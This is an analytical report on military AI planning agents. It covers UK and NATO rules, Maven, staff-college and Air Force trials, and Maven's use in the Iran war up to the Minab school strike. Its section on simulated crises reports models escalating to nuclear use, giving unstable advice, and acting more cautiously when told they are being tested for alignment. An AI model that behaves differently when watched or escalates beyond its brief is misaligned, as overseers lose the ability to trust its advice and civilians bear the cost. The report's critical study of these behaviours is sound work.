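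How closely units follow these rules is uncertain. In a cover note, the ministry called them an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. In November 2024 it had no set competency profiles for AI roles. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, a brief summary of a research paper, mentions eight areas of difficulty in applying the rules, including handling evidence and how people and AI interact. The second part of JSP 936 contains the practical guidance and may include the working method that a staff needs, but according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for a research project with the ministry's science laboratory, the public cannot read it.

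The UK Ministry of Defence is buying AI quickly. In January 2026 it named 26 companies that will develop decision-support software for the British Army's Asgard programme over four years, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026). In June the Defence Secretary and senior leaders wrote to all defence personnel about the importance of adopting AI faster than Britain's adversaries (*Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, 2026). The ministry is also building a Digital Targeting Web, which POST, Parliament's science and technology office, describes as a series of connected systems meant to speed up targeting decisions. The ministry's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) sets out six challenges for the project, including providing "skills, training and tools".

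British policy on weapons may be loosening. The 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Al Carns, as armed forces minister, told the Financial Times in May 2026 that it must be possible to remove the human when necessary. *Βρετανία* (2026), from the Greek business outlet Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, adds that Carns saw no contradiction with official policy. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports similar debates in other NATO countries. Such a change would not directly alter the rules for planning agents, but it would make their target lists more consequential.

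### NATO has the software

NATO's communications agency (NCIA) and Palantir completed the purchase of a NATO version of the Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The procurement took six months and was one of the fastest in NATO's history, according to Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*. That August, some staff at the Joint Warfare Centre, which directs NATO's largest exercises, received training on the system (Joint Warfare Centre, 2025).

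Maven reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, with accreditation for classified networks. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs NATO's Maven task force, who describes this as authority to use it "for everything, including exercises, missions and activities". But accreditation doesn't establish how far a planner should trust the system's output. Janes quotes Vice Admiral Morley as saying of the system, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". He wanted AI to enhance decisions under clear constraints.

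NATO's manual on joint targeting, AJP-3.9, would be a natural place for those constraints. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), an August 2026 paper for the British defence institute RUSI, still relied on the November 2021 edition, which predates both the Maven purchase and ChatGPT. That edition's approvals presumably still apply to whatever a targeting agent proposes, but it is very unlikely to provide for a language model that drafts the case for a strike. The manual's age is no evidence either way about NATO's planning doctrine or any restricted instructions that Maven's users may have.

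NATO's principles for responsible military AI date from 2021 and range from lawfulness to bias mitigation. The Ministry of Defence says Britain's five principles (human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability) closely align with NATO's. Both sets, like the Pentagon's 2020 principles, apply to AI that gives advice, but they are too general for an inspector to check compliance against. In 2024 a NATO review board was developing a certification standard that could be more specific, at least about testing.

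### What Chinese military writing can show

Chinese officers write a great deal about "intelligentized" warfare, their term for war in which AI is used throughout sensing, command and weapons. Most of this writing is not doctrine. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) does not publish the regulations its staffs follow. Its official media operate at a lower level, though The Strategist's *China military watch* explains that they feed into the development of operational concepts and doctrine. An article in the PLA's newspaper, PLA Daily, therefore shows which ideas are respectable in the force, but not what headquarters officers have to do.

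The Washington Times (2026) describes a Chinese report on air warfare by the military author Chai Shan, translated by a US Air Force research institute. Chai expects clusters of uncrewed aircraft to fight under the control of AI "decision-making and management systems". This is a forecast, like the new chapter in the Pentagon's targeting doctrine. The institute thinks the report has "the imprimatur of orthodoxy", but that is an American judgment about a Chinese text.

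PLA Daily has published both warnings about AI's limits and calls to adopt it faster. An article on New Year's Eve 2024 argued that AI lacks self-awareness and must remain a tool guided by human judgment, according to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025). Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* reports that a commentary published after the US-Israeli campaign against Iran called AI-driven warfare a "turning point" and urged the PLA to integrate AI faster. The two positions are compatible, because a force can want more AI in its headquarters and still insist that commanders decide. However, both articles aim to persuade the force, and neither assigns responsibility to a particular post.

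Purchasing records are better evidence of what the PLA wants. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examined thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and found that the PLA was seeking AI decision-support systems and tools for fusing data. A request doesn't prove that a supplier delivered a working system or that any staff uses one.

Western analysts mostly think that the hopes of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) for AI exceed its preparation. NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* reports that PLA researchers regard AI-enabled command as the next development but a distant one, hindered by political risk, unreliable systems, poor data and a shortage of talent. Takshashila's *What’s so Intelligent About China’s Warfare?* (2026) argues that PLA writers often treat AI as a shortcut that makes up for missing combat experience and immature doctrine.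 In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) find that many PLA decision-makers are starting to recognise the difficulties, including vulnerabilities that an enemy could exploit.

These readings are plausible, but they rest on what the PLA lets outsiders see. Public writing shows that the PLA is interested in AI that advises commanders. Because of secrecy, outsiders can't tell how it tests such systems, trains people to use them or divides the work in a headquarters. The lack of a public Chinese manual is not evidence that Chinese staffs have none.

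### What 45 states endorsed at A Coruña

*Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026) is the international text that deals most directly with AI advice. It came from the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. It states that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and that the appropriate level of human involvement depends on the operation, the task, the technology and human factors such as training and fatigue. Fatigue matters because a tired commander may be less able to question a recommendation.

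The declaration also recommends testing systems for defined uses, giving people time to become familiar with a system before they use it in operations, keeping audit trails and reporting incidents. It encourages clear chains of command, and invites states to secure accountability through doctrine and through tactics, techniques and procedures. It leaves armed forces to write the working methods that a staff would need. The declaration is not legally binding.

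Support for the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has grown slowly. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that 35 of the 85 states at the summit signed it. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research school, counted 40 signatories later that month, compared with more than 60 for the 2024 document. The declaration's own list has since reached 45 and includes Britain, France, Australia and Ukraine. Israel, which has used AI-supported target databases in war, is not on the list, and neither are the United States and China.

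Of NATO's 32 members, 24 have joined the declaration. The eight that haven't include the United States, Poland and the three Baltic states. Their reasons may be unrelated to decision support, and the Pentagon's own 2020 principles overlap with much of the text. But the declaration can't serve as NATO's common minimum standard while the United States, which supplies much of the alliance's military AI, remains outside it.

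### When allied staffs follow different rules

Suppose a British artillery regiment supports the American brigade at the river. At 02:15 the brigade asks the regiment to shell the quarry and attaches its AI agent's estimate. Under JSP 936, British forces apply British legal and ethical rules to any AI they use abroad. Before they use foreign-developed AI, a responsible officer or a delegate must be satisfied that it meets British policy.

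It is debatable whether reading an American estimate counts as using American AI. The Ministry of Defence recognises that allies may share an AI system's output as well as the system, but its approval rule mentions only AI and "related data". A cautious officer would want someone to approve the agent before reading its estimate, but a colleague could reasonably treat the estimate like any other allied intelligence.

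If the cautious officer wins the argument, the regiment asks for the original reports and has an analyst read them. That might take 20 minutes, while the American timetable allows five. The brigade may then pass the task to another unit without cancelling the first request, and both units may fire. Tollast and colleagues want allies to align their targeting policies, procedures and systems partly to prevent such redundant strikes. They also note that only ministers and senior officials may approve some sensitive targets. A minister in London would need to know that an ally's agent had shaped the case for the strike, and the file might not show it.

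The opposite failure, in which the British staff relies on an agent without knowing it, is harder to spot. It can happen when an American liaison officer copies the agent's estimate into an ordinary message, which has no label because the British labelling rule doesn't bind Americans. If the British staff then enters the launchers on its own map and shares the map, the American agent may count the British entry as a third source.

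Coalitions have long dealt with national limits on the use of force. A government tells its contingent which missions it may not carry out, and a national officer refuses them when they come up. Planners can see the refusal and give the job to someone else. A limit on relying on AI agents is harder to enforce, because an agent's work may already be in the shared map, the target list and the timetable by the time anyone objects.

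Common software solves only part of this, because officers from several countries can look at the same Maven screen while their governments allow them to rely on different parts of it. *Policy Cards* (2025) proposes rules that software can read, including a design for a mission-planning assistant that coordinates a coalition's drones. The assistant could not use force by itself, would have to refer target designations to a person, and would log every override. Rules like these could stop an agent from sending one nation's drone on a task that its government forbids, but could not control how much a tired officer believes a summary. Nobody has yet shown that the design works in a real coalition.

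War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* urges allied governments to agree now on which judgments should stay human, before they fully integrate decision-support systems. Maven has been fully operational since June, so NATO has already lost some of that time. Allies might reach a narrower agreement sooner, to label every estimate that an agent helped write and attach the original reports, so that each staff could apply its own national rule.

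Britain would still have trouble checking American agents. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) explains that British evaluators' access to American models depends on trust and goodwill. The officer who has to be satisfied that an American agent meets British policy may therefore lack the access to check. Some politicians in London also fear a "kill switch" that would let the United States cut off a system British forces rely on. On 22 September, the two governments announced a partnership to make their forces more interoperable, which will probably bring more American AI into British headquarters.

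Differences between allies' rules can also be useful. A staff that is not allowed to rely on the agent has a reason to question the patrol directly, and a British officer who called to ask about the quarry might have heard about the families sheltering there. This only works if the officer starts from the patrol's report rather than the American summary.

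## What happens when staffs try agents in schools and exercises?

Officers have started to work out methods by trial where the manuals offer none. Since 2024, three American military colleges, an infantry brigade and the Air Force have used language models or agents in planning and published something about the results. Most of the accounts come from people who ran the trials or from the services' own press offices.

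### Two students against fourteen

The trial closest to a brigade's daily work took place at the US Army Command and General Staff College, which prepares majors for staff posts. Small Wars Journal published the account in April 2026. Fourteen students prepared a briefing by hand for mission analysis, the second step of the MDMP. Two others built four agents on Vantage, a Palantir data platform, and used them to produce the same briefing. One agent worked from the whole order and drafted estimates, tasks and constraints. Another covered only intelligence, such as terrain and the enemy's likely layout. A third merged their output into a timeline, a problem statement and a mission statement, and the fourth turned everything into slides.

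The fourteen students took about five hours, although the parts listed in the article (4.5 hours of analysis, half an hour on slides and half an hour of rehearsal) add up to 5.5. The pair took two hours, one to set up the agents and one to run them, so they were about two and a half times as fast. The difference in labour was much larger, at about 70 person-hours for the students and 4 for the pair. That is a ratio of more than 17 to 1, or about 19 to 1 if the students took 5.5 hours.

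These ratios overstate the agents' advantage. Fourteen students are seldom all busy at once, and they were there to learn as well as to produce a briefing. The pair's two hours also include no listed time for rehearsal or for checking the output against the order, but much of the setup hour would not recur with the next order. The trial therefore shows that producing a draft with an agent takes little staff time, but not how much time it takes to produce a checked draft.

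An instructor and a student at the college, who wrote the article, rated how closely the agents' briefing matched the human one, with 100% meaning an exact match. The agents' briefing scored 60% overall and 90% without the slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents could describe but not draw. The intelligence section, which needs many such graphics, scored 30%.

Similarity to a human product is a poor measure of quality. Suppose the brigade at the river had run the same comparison, and its human staff had missed the aid group's message about families in the quarry. An agent that found the message would then score lower than one that also missed it. The staff-college paper rated the agents' problem and mission statements clearer than the students', but a clearer statement is not an exact match, so a score of 60% could describe a briefing that was much worse than the students'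 or, in places, better.

The article doesn't mention an outside grader or any attempt to hide which briefing was which. A single trial graded this way can show that two officers with available tools can produce a plausible mission analysis in an afternoon, but not how often they would succeed. The trial is better evidence of failure, because one example is enough to prove that something can go wrong. For instance, the agents' briefing lacked a risk assessment, which the article attributes to a gap in their instructions. The slide-making agent also couldn't see the original order, so it couldn't detect what the earlier agents had left out.

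### What the drafts leave out

The staff-college agents ran on the equivalent of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 newer models on mission analysis, with a better grading method. Most of the team works for Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in how the Pentagon measures planning tools. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve staff documents. They also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements. Most were points that a sound briefing should contain, and the rest were mistakes it should avoid. Another model graded each briefing against this list.

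The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the main group of models, briefings included 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that had to be assembled from several facts, and 33% of those that a planner had to infer. About six in ten failures were plain omissions. In one case, the documents named seven partner governments, but Claude Opus 5 wrote only "willing regional partners". The staff could not plan from that phrase, and a commander reading it would not notice anything wrong.

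The models did well at carrying constraints forward from the order (72%) but badly at working out what information the commander would need for later decisions (31%). They also fell into traps the experts had set, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. In the briefing's list of known facts, they made the flagged mistake 44% of the time. The summary that changed "may be carrying rockets" to "probable rocket launchers" was an invented example of a common error.

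These results also cast doubt on the staff college's explanation for its missing risk assessment. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used a prompt that named all twelve parts of mission analysis, including risk, and the models still left a lot out. Letting them reason for longer made little difference. Better instructions would probably close some gaps, but the drafts would still be incomplete.

The team collected no human briefings, so nobody knows whether a tired brigade staff would score above 62%. The models also received all the documents in one prompt and could write no more than 3,000 words. An agent that could reread the documents and check its own draft might do better. Expert graders also disagree about such work. When four qualified planners marked the same sample, their agreement score was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the same reason,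 the staff college's single percentages need a wide margin of error.

A content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefings in mid-sentence without explanation, a failure unrelated to the model's planning skill. All nine concerned the same two crises. A version supplied to the armed forces might have different filters, but a headquarters would want to check this before an operation.

### More turns in the wargame

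Staffs could use the time saved on drafting to test the plan. The same staff college tried this in November 2025 with a wargame run by an agent that five students and instructors had built in a little over a week. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) reports that 32 students played nine turns in a day, compared with about two in the usual game with dice. Each turn took about 20 minutes. The students entered their plans, and the agent returned about a page and a half on the results, including the enemy's reaction. The students reviewed that output and sent back corrections.

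Hauck, writing for the college's public affairs office, reports that the agent exposed blind spots in the students' plans. This is plausible because nine turns give a plan more chances to fail than two. But Hauck doesn't say how many blind spots the agent exposed, compare them with what the dice game reveals, or measure whether the simulated enemy behaved like a real one. If the simulated enemy was unrealistic, extra turns could make a staff more confident in a plan that would work only against the software.

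### "The machine said it was okay"

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a worse experience at the US Army War College, which teaches more senior officers. On 18 July 2025, a team in a Pacific wargame was using Donovan, a Scale AI planning tool running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Earlier experiments had made the organisers wary, so they discouraged the team from using AI at the start. As soon as the rules allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution. Donovan's plan looked sound but required resources the team did not have.

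The players took about half an hour to notice. Even then, one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf believe that the early recommendation anchored the team, shaping everything the players considered afterwards, and that the team nearly lost the game because of it.

One remark in a classroom is weak evidence of how common automation bias is, and controlled experiments measure it better. Human planners also write plans that ignore resources and then grow attached to them, and the article does not report how a team without Donovan fared. The team did find the fault, but late, and one officer kept deferring to the software afterward. A brigade with only a few minutes to decide about a quarry would not have the half hour.

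The other War College example comes from 1 July 2025, when students on a course for Army strategists wrote policy responses to a Chinese cyberattack. None of them mentioned Taiwan, and neither did Donovan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative models cannot reason "abductively", meaning that they cannot draw inferences about unprecedented problems. In their view, command requires judgment about the unknown, and such models only project patterns from their training data.

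The exercise does not show that the model is unable to reason about anything new. Taiwan comes up constantly in writing about conflict between the United States and China, so a model trained on that writing has plenty of patterns to draw on. The students missed Taiwan too, although they supposedly have the ability that the model lacks. A simpler explanation is that the scenario did not mention Taiwan, and the model answered the question as the students had framed it. Failing to look beyond that framing is still a real weakness in an assistant meant to widen a staff's thinking.

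The claim looks weaker still against the models of late 2026, and Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call their evidence anecdotal. The crises in the MA-Bench tests are invented, and the documents were not on the public internet. The models met a third of the hardest requirements, which appear in none of the documents. A system that could only repeat familiar material should fail nearly all of them. Some of the passes probably come from knowing military doctrine well, but "cannot" overstates the problem. Current models can often draw an inference that nobody has written down for them, though they miss more of these inferences than they make. This weaker finding is more useful to a staff, which can plan around a known failure rate.

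### A brigade that wrote its own plan first

At Fort Polk, Louisiana, an infantry brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI during a training rotation, but not to develop the central idea of each plan. Three captains on its staff wrote for the Modern War Institute that the brigade produced three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each. This met the Army's rule that a headquarters should use no more than a third of the available time and leave the rest to its subordinate units.

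In the twelfth hour of one planning cycle, the lead plans officer stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for 20 minutes. The intelligence and fire support officers added details while software transcribed the discussion. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the order in the Army's standard format. Another tool had already extracted tasks, constraints and deadlines from the division's order, which helped the brigade send its battalions a warning order within an hour.

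At Fort Polk, the plans officer developed courses of action by hand with the commander and the operations officer, without asking AI to generate any. The War College team had instead asked AI for a plan first and then tried to think about it. The Fort Polk officers had committed to a concept before the software wrote anything, so no machine proposal could anchor them. Later, the brigade's executive officer had an AI tool generate awkward questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery's schedule if the main attack broke through half an hour early. A question like that might have brought up Taiwan at the War College.

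The drafts contained serious errors, including wrong unit names, phase lines out of sequence, and control measures that did not exist in the original order. Some travel time estimates were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains write that the section chiefs caught these mistakes, and they credit training and discipline, but their list can't include errors that nobody noticed.

The trial also had no comparison group. The captains believe that 23 hours is better than most brigades achieve at the training centre, but they give no figures for other brigades. Visiting brigades fight the centre's resident opposing force, but the article does not report how the three plans fared against it.

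Fort Polk's section chiefs could catch mistakes because they were working in their own fields. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) found that students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College tended to use AI when working outside theirs. During the 2024–2025 academic year, the college gave a small number of students a language-model tool in four of its five planning exercises. An artillery officer was much keener to use it when playing a logistics or information planner than when planning artillery. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own specialties and often found the tool's answers redundant.

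This is a sensible way to learn an unfamiliar job, but the people who gain most from an agent's knowledge are often the least able to tell when the agent is wrong. An artillery officer standing in for a logistician, for example, may not recognise a wrong fuel figure.

Chapa and Cantu relied on surveys and the vendor's usage data. Students used the tool most during mission analysis and less in later steps, when they tended to ask one another instead. Those who kept using it reported better answers, perhaps because they had learned to use it well or because only satisfied users persisted. The college did not measure the plans' quality, so it is unclear whether students lost anything by using the tool less. Chapa and Cantu think they did, and want planning teams reorganised around the tool.

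### The Air Force's races against the clock

The Air Force has come closest to a direct contest between people and software, in experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Developers watch crews solve battle-management problems, build tools to help them in about two weeks, and then compare results with and without the tools. The first experiment took place in April 2025, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*. The Air Force claimed that AI had made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes.

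The second experiment, in July 2025, was about choosing a weapon for each target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that human staff produced three options in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, or about 400 times as many per minute. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, far more than any commander could read, so a ranking step like the one at the river crossing would have to narrow them down first.

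Accounts differ on how good the software's plans were. The Department of War said the software was about as accurate as people, but Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the experiments, told Breaking Defense that some of the plans were not completely viable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. Both accounts could be true, since the human crews presumably made mistakes too. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and one quick change to an algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%.

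The third experiment, in September 2025, produced the most impressive figures. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to devise complete courses of action, for example to protect a disabled ship or move aircraft from a damaged base. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an official account, reports that AI systems did this in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. Evaluators judged 97% of the best tool's options viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human options.

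The comparison is lopsided because it compares the best tool from seven development teams with human performance in general. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew, but the published account doesn't give the figures needed for either. Weather, which had caused trouble in July, affected the simulation only when organisers announced its effects manually.

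Col. John Ohlund, who led the experiment, added caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the crews under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had about 20 pages of new material to absorb, and unclassified stand-ins replaced the data that crews normally use. The company with the 97% score had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance beforehand so that its software could process them. Other developers told DefenseScoop that they had struggled to bring the data sources together.

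Some of these conditions are fair. In war, too, tired people face unfamiliar problems and have too much to read, and software that retains every line of the briefing has an advantage. But if half of a stressed crew's own plans don't work, as the 48% figure suggests, the same crew may also be poor at catching the software's subtler mistakes, which would weaken human oversight. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can execute.

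In May 2026 the Air Force linked several tools. One identified what was happening, the next matched it with available capabilities, and the last generated courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Capt. Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, as saying that crews completed five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken before. Analysts were still working on the data, and the article gives no error rate for the whole chain. Errors accumulate across a chain, so if three tools were each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only about 73% of the time.

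In another DASH in July, teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action (Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026)). From 17 to 29 July, the Army tested COA-GPT, its experimental plan generator, at Project Convergence Capstone 6 in California. The new version lets leaders direct the agents by drawing on a shared map, which may convey a plan better than typing. The Army aims to cut planning from days or hours to seconds (U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026)). It has published no results from the exercise, so outsiders cannot yet judge the quality of the plans.

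### Language models in simulated crises

At the War College, the students' final policy on the Chinese cyberattack was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. This was only one exercise, but *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were also significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

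Payne then had three models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Depending on the model, players used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of their games. They never chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

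Deadlines seem to have had a strong effect. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the story. The games also ended with a winner, which may have encouraged escalation. But staff planning always has a deadline, and telling an agent that time is short may change its advice. The games are also evidence against the theory that models only recite patterns, because the models formed detailed views of their rivals' beliefs and tried to exploit them.

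Another problem is that a model may not give the same advice twice. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), researchers from CSIS and Scale AI asked eight models each question about nuclear policy five times, shuffling the order of the options, and collected about 380,000 answers. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the prompts about escalation. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Seven of the eight did so most often when advising North Korea.

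A commander who sees one recommendation therefore can't tell whether the agent would make it again. In the river-crossing case, the planning agent ran once and the screen showed one ranking. Repeating the run would show whether the ranking was unstable, but even five matching rankings could all be wrong.

These studies might understate the problem if models behave more cautiously when they know they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. When he added a sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score dropped. The number of models influenced most by the chance of success also fell, from 17 to 8, and civilian casualties mattered most for the other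 12.

The sentence was unusually blunt, and Chupilkin did not test subtler hints, such as a scenario that reads like a classroom exercise. The task was also far from staff work, because the models received only "high" or "low" for each factor and had to answer as a national leader. The other two studies were also far from staff work, so none of the three shows how an agent would advise a brigade about a quarry. They do show that deadlines, wording and chance can change a model's advice when the facts stay the same.

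### Why the trials disagree

In every trial that compared times, the software was faster, by margins too large to result from careless measurement. The trials also generally found that models are good at turning material into orderly military text. Findings on quality differed, partly because the trials measured different things and used different judges.

| Trial | What people measured | Who judged the quality | Comparison |
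|---|---|---|---|
| Army staff college, mission analysis | Hours; likeness to a human briefing | The article's two authors | 14 students |
| Army staff college, wargame | Turns per day | No measure reported | The usual dice game |
| Army War College | Nothing numerical; staff observed the players | The observers | None reported |
| Brigade at Fort Polk | Hours per order | Its own section chiefs, who checked the drafts | None |
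| Marine Corps staff college | Frequency of use; survey answers | The users, for the tool's answers only | None |
| Air Force, September 2025 | Minutes; share of workable options | Air Force evaluators | Human crews |

Only the Air Force judged the quality of the options and also gave people the same problems, and its human crews did badly. Expert judges might have assessed the Fort Polk orders or the staff-college briefing differently.

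The disagreement about how agents affect officers' thinking is harder to explain. The staff-college paper credits agents with exposing hidden assumptions, while the War College team saw an agent's plan close off the players' own ideas. The order of work may explain some of the difference. At Fort Polk and in the staff-college wargame, officers made their own plan before using the software to question or test it. The War College team started with the software's plan. No trial has randomly assigned staffs to one order or the other, though a college with a few spare classrooms could run one in a week.

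No published trial reports how a plan made with agents fared against a live opponent, or measures how a staff copes when the network fails. The captains from Fort Polk urge brigades to rehearse without their tools, but the captains' own tools ran on a connected, unclassified network that nobody was attacking. The longest trial lasted one academic year, and a few students used a tool occasionally. Officers who work with the same agent every night for six months might learn where it tends to fail, or they might stop checking its work.

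## What has wartime use taught?

US forces have used the Maven system since 2017, far longer than any published trial has lasted, and they relied on it heavily in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The evidence from that war needs careful reading because the official statements come from people promoting the software, and most accounts of its failures come from anonymous sources, often relayed by a second news outlet.

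### Maven grew faster than its doctrine

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave Congress the official history of Project Maven in his May 2026 *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026). By his account, analysts were spending 16-hour days watching drone video for rare signs of a threat. Maven first trained models to spot objects of interest in the video and alert an analyst. The models worked, but analysts still had to transfer the results between slides and eight unconnected screens. Engineers then embedded with the units, studied how they worked and built software to support the whole job.

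The result was the Maven Smart System, a shared display for command as well as intelligence. By May 2026 it had more than 50,000 users and reached from operators in the field to the president. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the system has more than 150 data inputs.

This growth made it harder for users to check what the system showed them. An analyst who gets an alert about a truck can check the same video frame to see whether it is a truck. A commander looking at a target on Maven's map sees a result that combines imagery, database entries and other people's judgments. The map may still look correct even if one of those entries is ten years old.

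By March 2026, all the combatant commands, the large headquarters that run US operations, were using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government. A memo that month announced plans to make it a program of record, and Stanley said in May that the transition was still under way. The new chapter on AI in the joint targeting publication came out in April, about nine years after Project Maven began and weeks into the Iran war, in which US forces used Maven. A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the revision drew on sources including exercises, wargames and forecasts. NDTV reports that it is unclear whether the revision includes any lessons from that war.

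Commands surely had local instructions for Maven long before that, some of them classified. Waiting also had some merit, since a manual written in 2018 for tagging drone video would have been of little use to a headquarters planning a campaign. But Maven changed gradually, and no single change forced anyone to ask whether the old rules still applied.

The Pentagon's general AI platform had deployed more than 60,000 agents by May, and Stanley told Congress that such agents, including some that give guidance on the law of armed conflict, are "replacing static manuals". The statement suggests that some officials now expect software to do part of what manuals do. A manual gives every reader the same text, approved by a named authority, whereas an agent may give two officers different answers to the same question, as the models did in the CSIS tests on nuclear policy.

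### The pace of the Iran war

US and Israeli forces attacked Iran together. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets came under attack in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month. Stanley credits Maven and a companion data platform with enabling US forces to strike that many.

Claims about the time saved vary a good deal. Stanley's statement contains two, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a third, and Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays a fourth from Bloomberg's sources.

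| Work that became faster | Before | With the software | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Targeting timelines" | Days | Seconds | Official: Stanley |
| Synchronising targeting across the Middle East command | Weeks | Hours | Official: Stanley |
| Unspecified "processes" | Hours, sometimes days | Seconds | Statement quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Preparing proposed target lists | Hours | Minutes | Journalist's sources, in Zee News |

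Cutting a task from an hour to a minute makes it 60 times as fast, while cutting it from a day to a second makes it more than 86,000 times as fast, so the claims probably describe different tasks. The last claim is the most useful because it names staff work that an outsider can recognise. "Days into seconds" is hard to interpret because nobody can check in seconds whether a building is still a barracks. Either the figure leaves out the checking or there was very little of it.

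The strike rate also doesn't measure how long analysts spent checking each target. Staffs had prepared the first day's targets before the war, so an analyst could have spent a week on a building that a missile hit in the first hour.

Some of the work had little to do with choosing targets. Stanley reports that the data platform shared logistics and personnel records, and that the Maven team added new sources of intercepted signals and met requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. Transportation Command also used a tool to summarise diplomatic cables.

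Commercial language models were also used, though their role is poorly documented. Anthropic, which has fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on military use, supplied tools for the Iran operations, according to NDTV. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that the company's model Claude works with Maven but does not directly create targets. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cites a March Washington Post report that Maven, with AI built in, was generating and prioritising targets. Both reports could be right, since Maven contains software other than Claude. But a model that only summarises intelligence can still affect which target comes first, as the agents did at the river crossing.

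### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The counts differ. NDTV reports that at least 123 children died. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites Iranian state media as reporting 168 children and 14 teachers killed. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites the same media for a total of 168 deaths and says there has been no final accounting.

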